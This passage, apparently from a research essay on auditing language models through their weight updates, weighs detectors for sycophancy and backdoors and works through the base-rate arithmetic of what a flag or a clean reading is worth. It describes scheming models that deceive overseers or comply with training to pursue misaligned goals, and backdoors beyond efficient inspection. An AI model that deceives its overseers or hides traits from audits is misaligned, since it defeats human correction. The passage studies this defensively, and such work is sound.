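If a developer trained a model to recognise sycophancy in other models' answers, the training data would be full of flattery, and the weight update might share several directions with that of a sycophantic model. An auditor who compared the two updates could easily flag the first model as sycophantic.

Minder and colleagues' 91% mostly reflects success at identifying topics. For a model trained on harmful medical advice, they counted "medical" as a correct identification of the broad subject, but an auditor who learned only that could not tell the model from a good medical assistant. The agent's description was detailed enough to score at least 4 out of 5 for only 30% of the models.

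The top directions of safety updates also helped models learn maths, and some detectors failed when the training recipe changed. Both findings are further reasons to insist on matched controls.

### Behaviour in the conditions that matter

A specific mark may still have no effect in the setting the auditor needs to predict. Suppose an update makes a model flatter people in short conversations, and a company then uses the model to edit code for hours without a user present. The weights are the same, but the inputs that activate the marked direction may never occur, or the rest of the model may respond to them differently. A claim about a disposition should therefore state its conditions, for example "agrees with false claims when a user makes them in conversation". The auditor can test that claim by deleting the marked direction and checking whether the behaviour stops, but the result covers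 only the prompts tried.

Traits that appear only in certain conditions are also harder to read. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) found that a few strong parts of a preference-training update accounted for most of the model's new behaviour. The weak remainder had little effect alone but seemed necessary for the full range of that behaviour. Conditional or weakly reinforced behaviour could remain fragile. An auditor who reads only the strong parts may therefore miss what the model does in rare cases.

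### Misalignment that arises from reasoning

Fierro and Roger raise a more general objection to their own method. Their contrastive weight vectors represent traits that training encouraged, such as an "evil" persona. But a model might do harm without such a persona. It could pursue an ordinary goal, reason about an unfamiliar situation and conclude that deceiving its overseers would help. If no training stage had strengthened deception, the weight update would contain no deception direction, so comparing it with known deceptive models would not detect the risk.

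They accept that this could become a serious problem for systems far more intelligent than people. Before then, they expect most serious misalignment to change the weights in ways that a comparison could plausibly detect. In one common account of scheming, training strengthens slightly misaligned goals and weakens the tendency toward ordinary good conduct, and the model then complies with its training to serve those goals. That change in goals would be part of the weight update.

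This reply is good, but it shows only that the weights would change, and an auditor also has to recognise the change. A vector built from cruel answers to simple questions may look nothing like the weight change from a slight shift in goals. Fierro and Roger acknowledge a related worry, that the method might detect only the kinds of misalignment that people can already recognise. The model's goals and its ability to reason are both in its weights, so the disposition has a basis there, but the auditor has no labelled example of it to compare with.

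Theory sets a further limit: someone can, in principle, plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights will find.

### What a flag is worth

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when bad models are rare. Suppose a detector flags 95% of bad models and 1% of good ones, and one model in 1,000 is bad. Among 100,000 models, 100 are bad and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 good ones. The chance that a flagged model is bad is therefore

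95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 0.087,

or about 9%.

That is still a large change from 0.1%, and a second test can raise the probability further. Suppose the auditor runs behavioural tests that catch 80% of bad models and wrongly flag 1% of good ones. If the two methods' errors are independent, 76 of the 95 bad models and about 10 of the 999 good ones will fail both. A model that fails both has about an 88% chance of being bad.

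### Why a clean reading is weaker evidence

In the same example, the detector clears 98,901 good models and 5 bad ones, so a cleared model has only a 0.005% chance of being bad. That chance is low mostly because only 0.1% of the models were bad to begin with. It also depends on the 95% detection rate, which an auditor would normally have measured on model organisms. The table shows what happens if the detector catches fewer bad models in practice, with the false-alarm rate still at 1% and one model in 1,000 still bad.

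| Detection rate | Chance of being bad after a flag | Chance of being bad after a clean reading |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8.7% | 0.005% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 0.051% |
| 30% | 2.9% | 0.071% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 0.091% |

With a detection rate of 30%, a flagged model is still about 29 times as likely to be bad as it was before the test. A clean reading gives almost no information, since it lowers the chance that the model is bad only from 0.100% to 0.071%.

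The detection rate is also the figure most likely to drop outside the laboratory. A weight reading misses traits that predate the examined stage, traits that the training method spread thinly over the weights, and harmful behaviour that the model reaches by reasoning. False alarms can also become more common, as they did when Lelle's detector was applied to adapters of a different rank, and a flag would then be weaker evidence.

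But a false alarm is easier to correct than a false clean reading, because a flag can give the auditor something definite to test, such as a possible trigger word or a habit that should appear in conversation. Running the model may then settle the question. A clean reading suggests no particular test, and it is correct only if the model has none of the harmful traits it could have acquired, by any route. A flag has to be right about only one. The auditor can narrow the claim that a model is clean, for example to "this preference-training stage did not install flattery", and check it with a method that has found flattery in models trained by the same recipe. The chance that a clean result is wrong is then known, but only for that trait and that stage.
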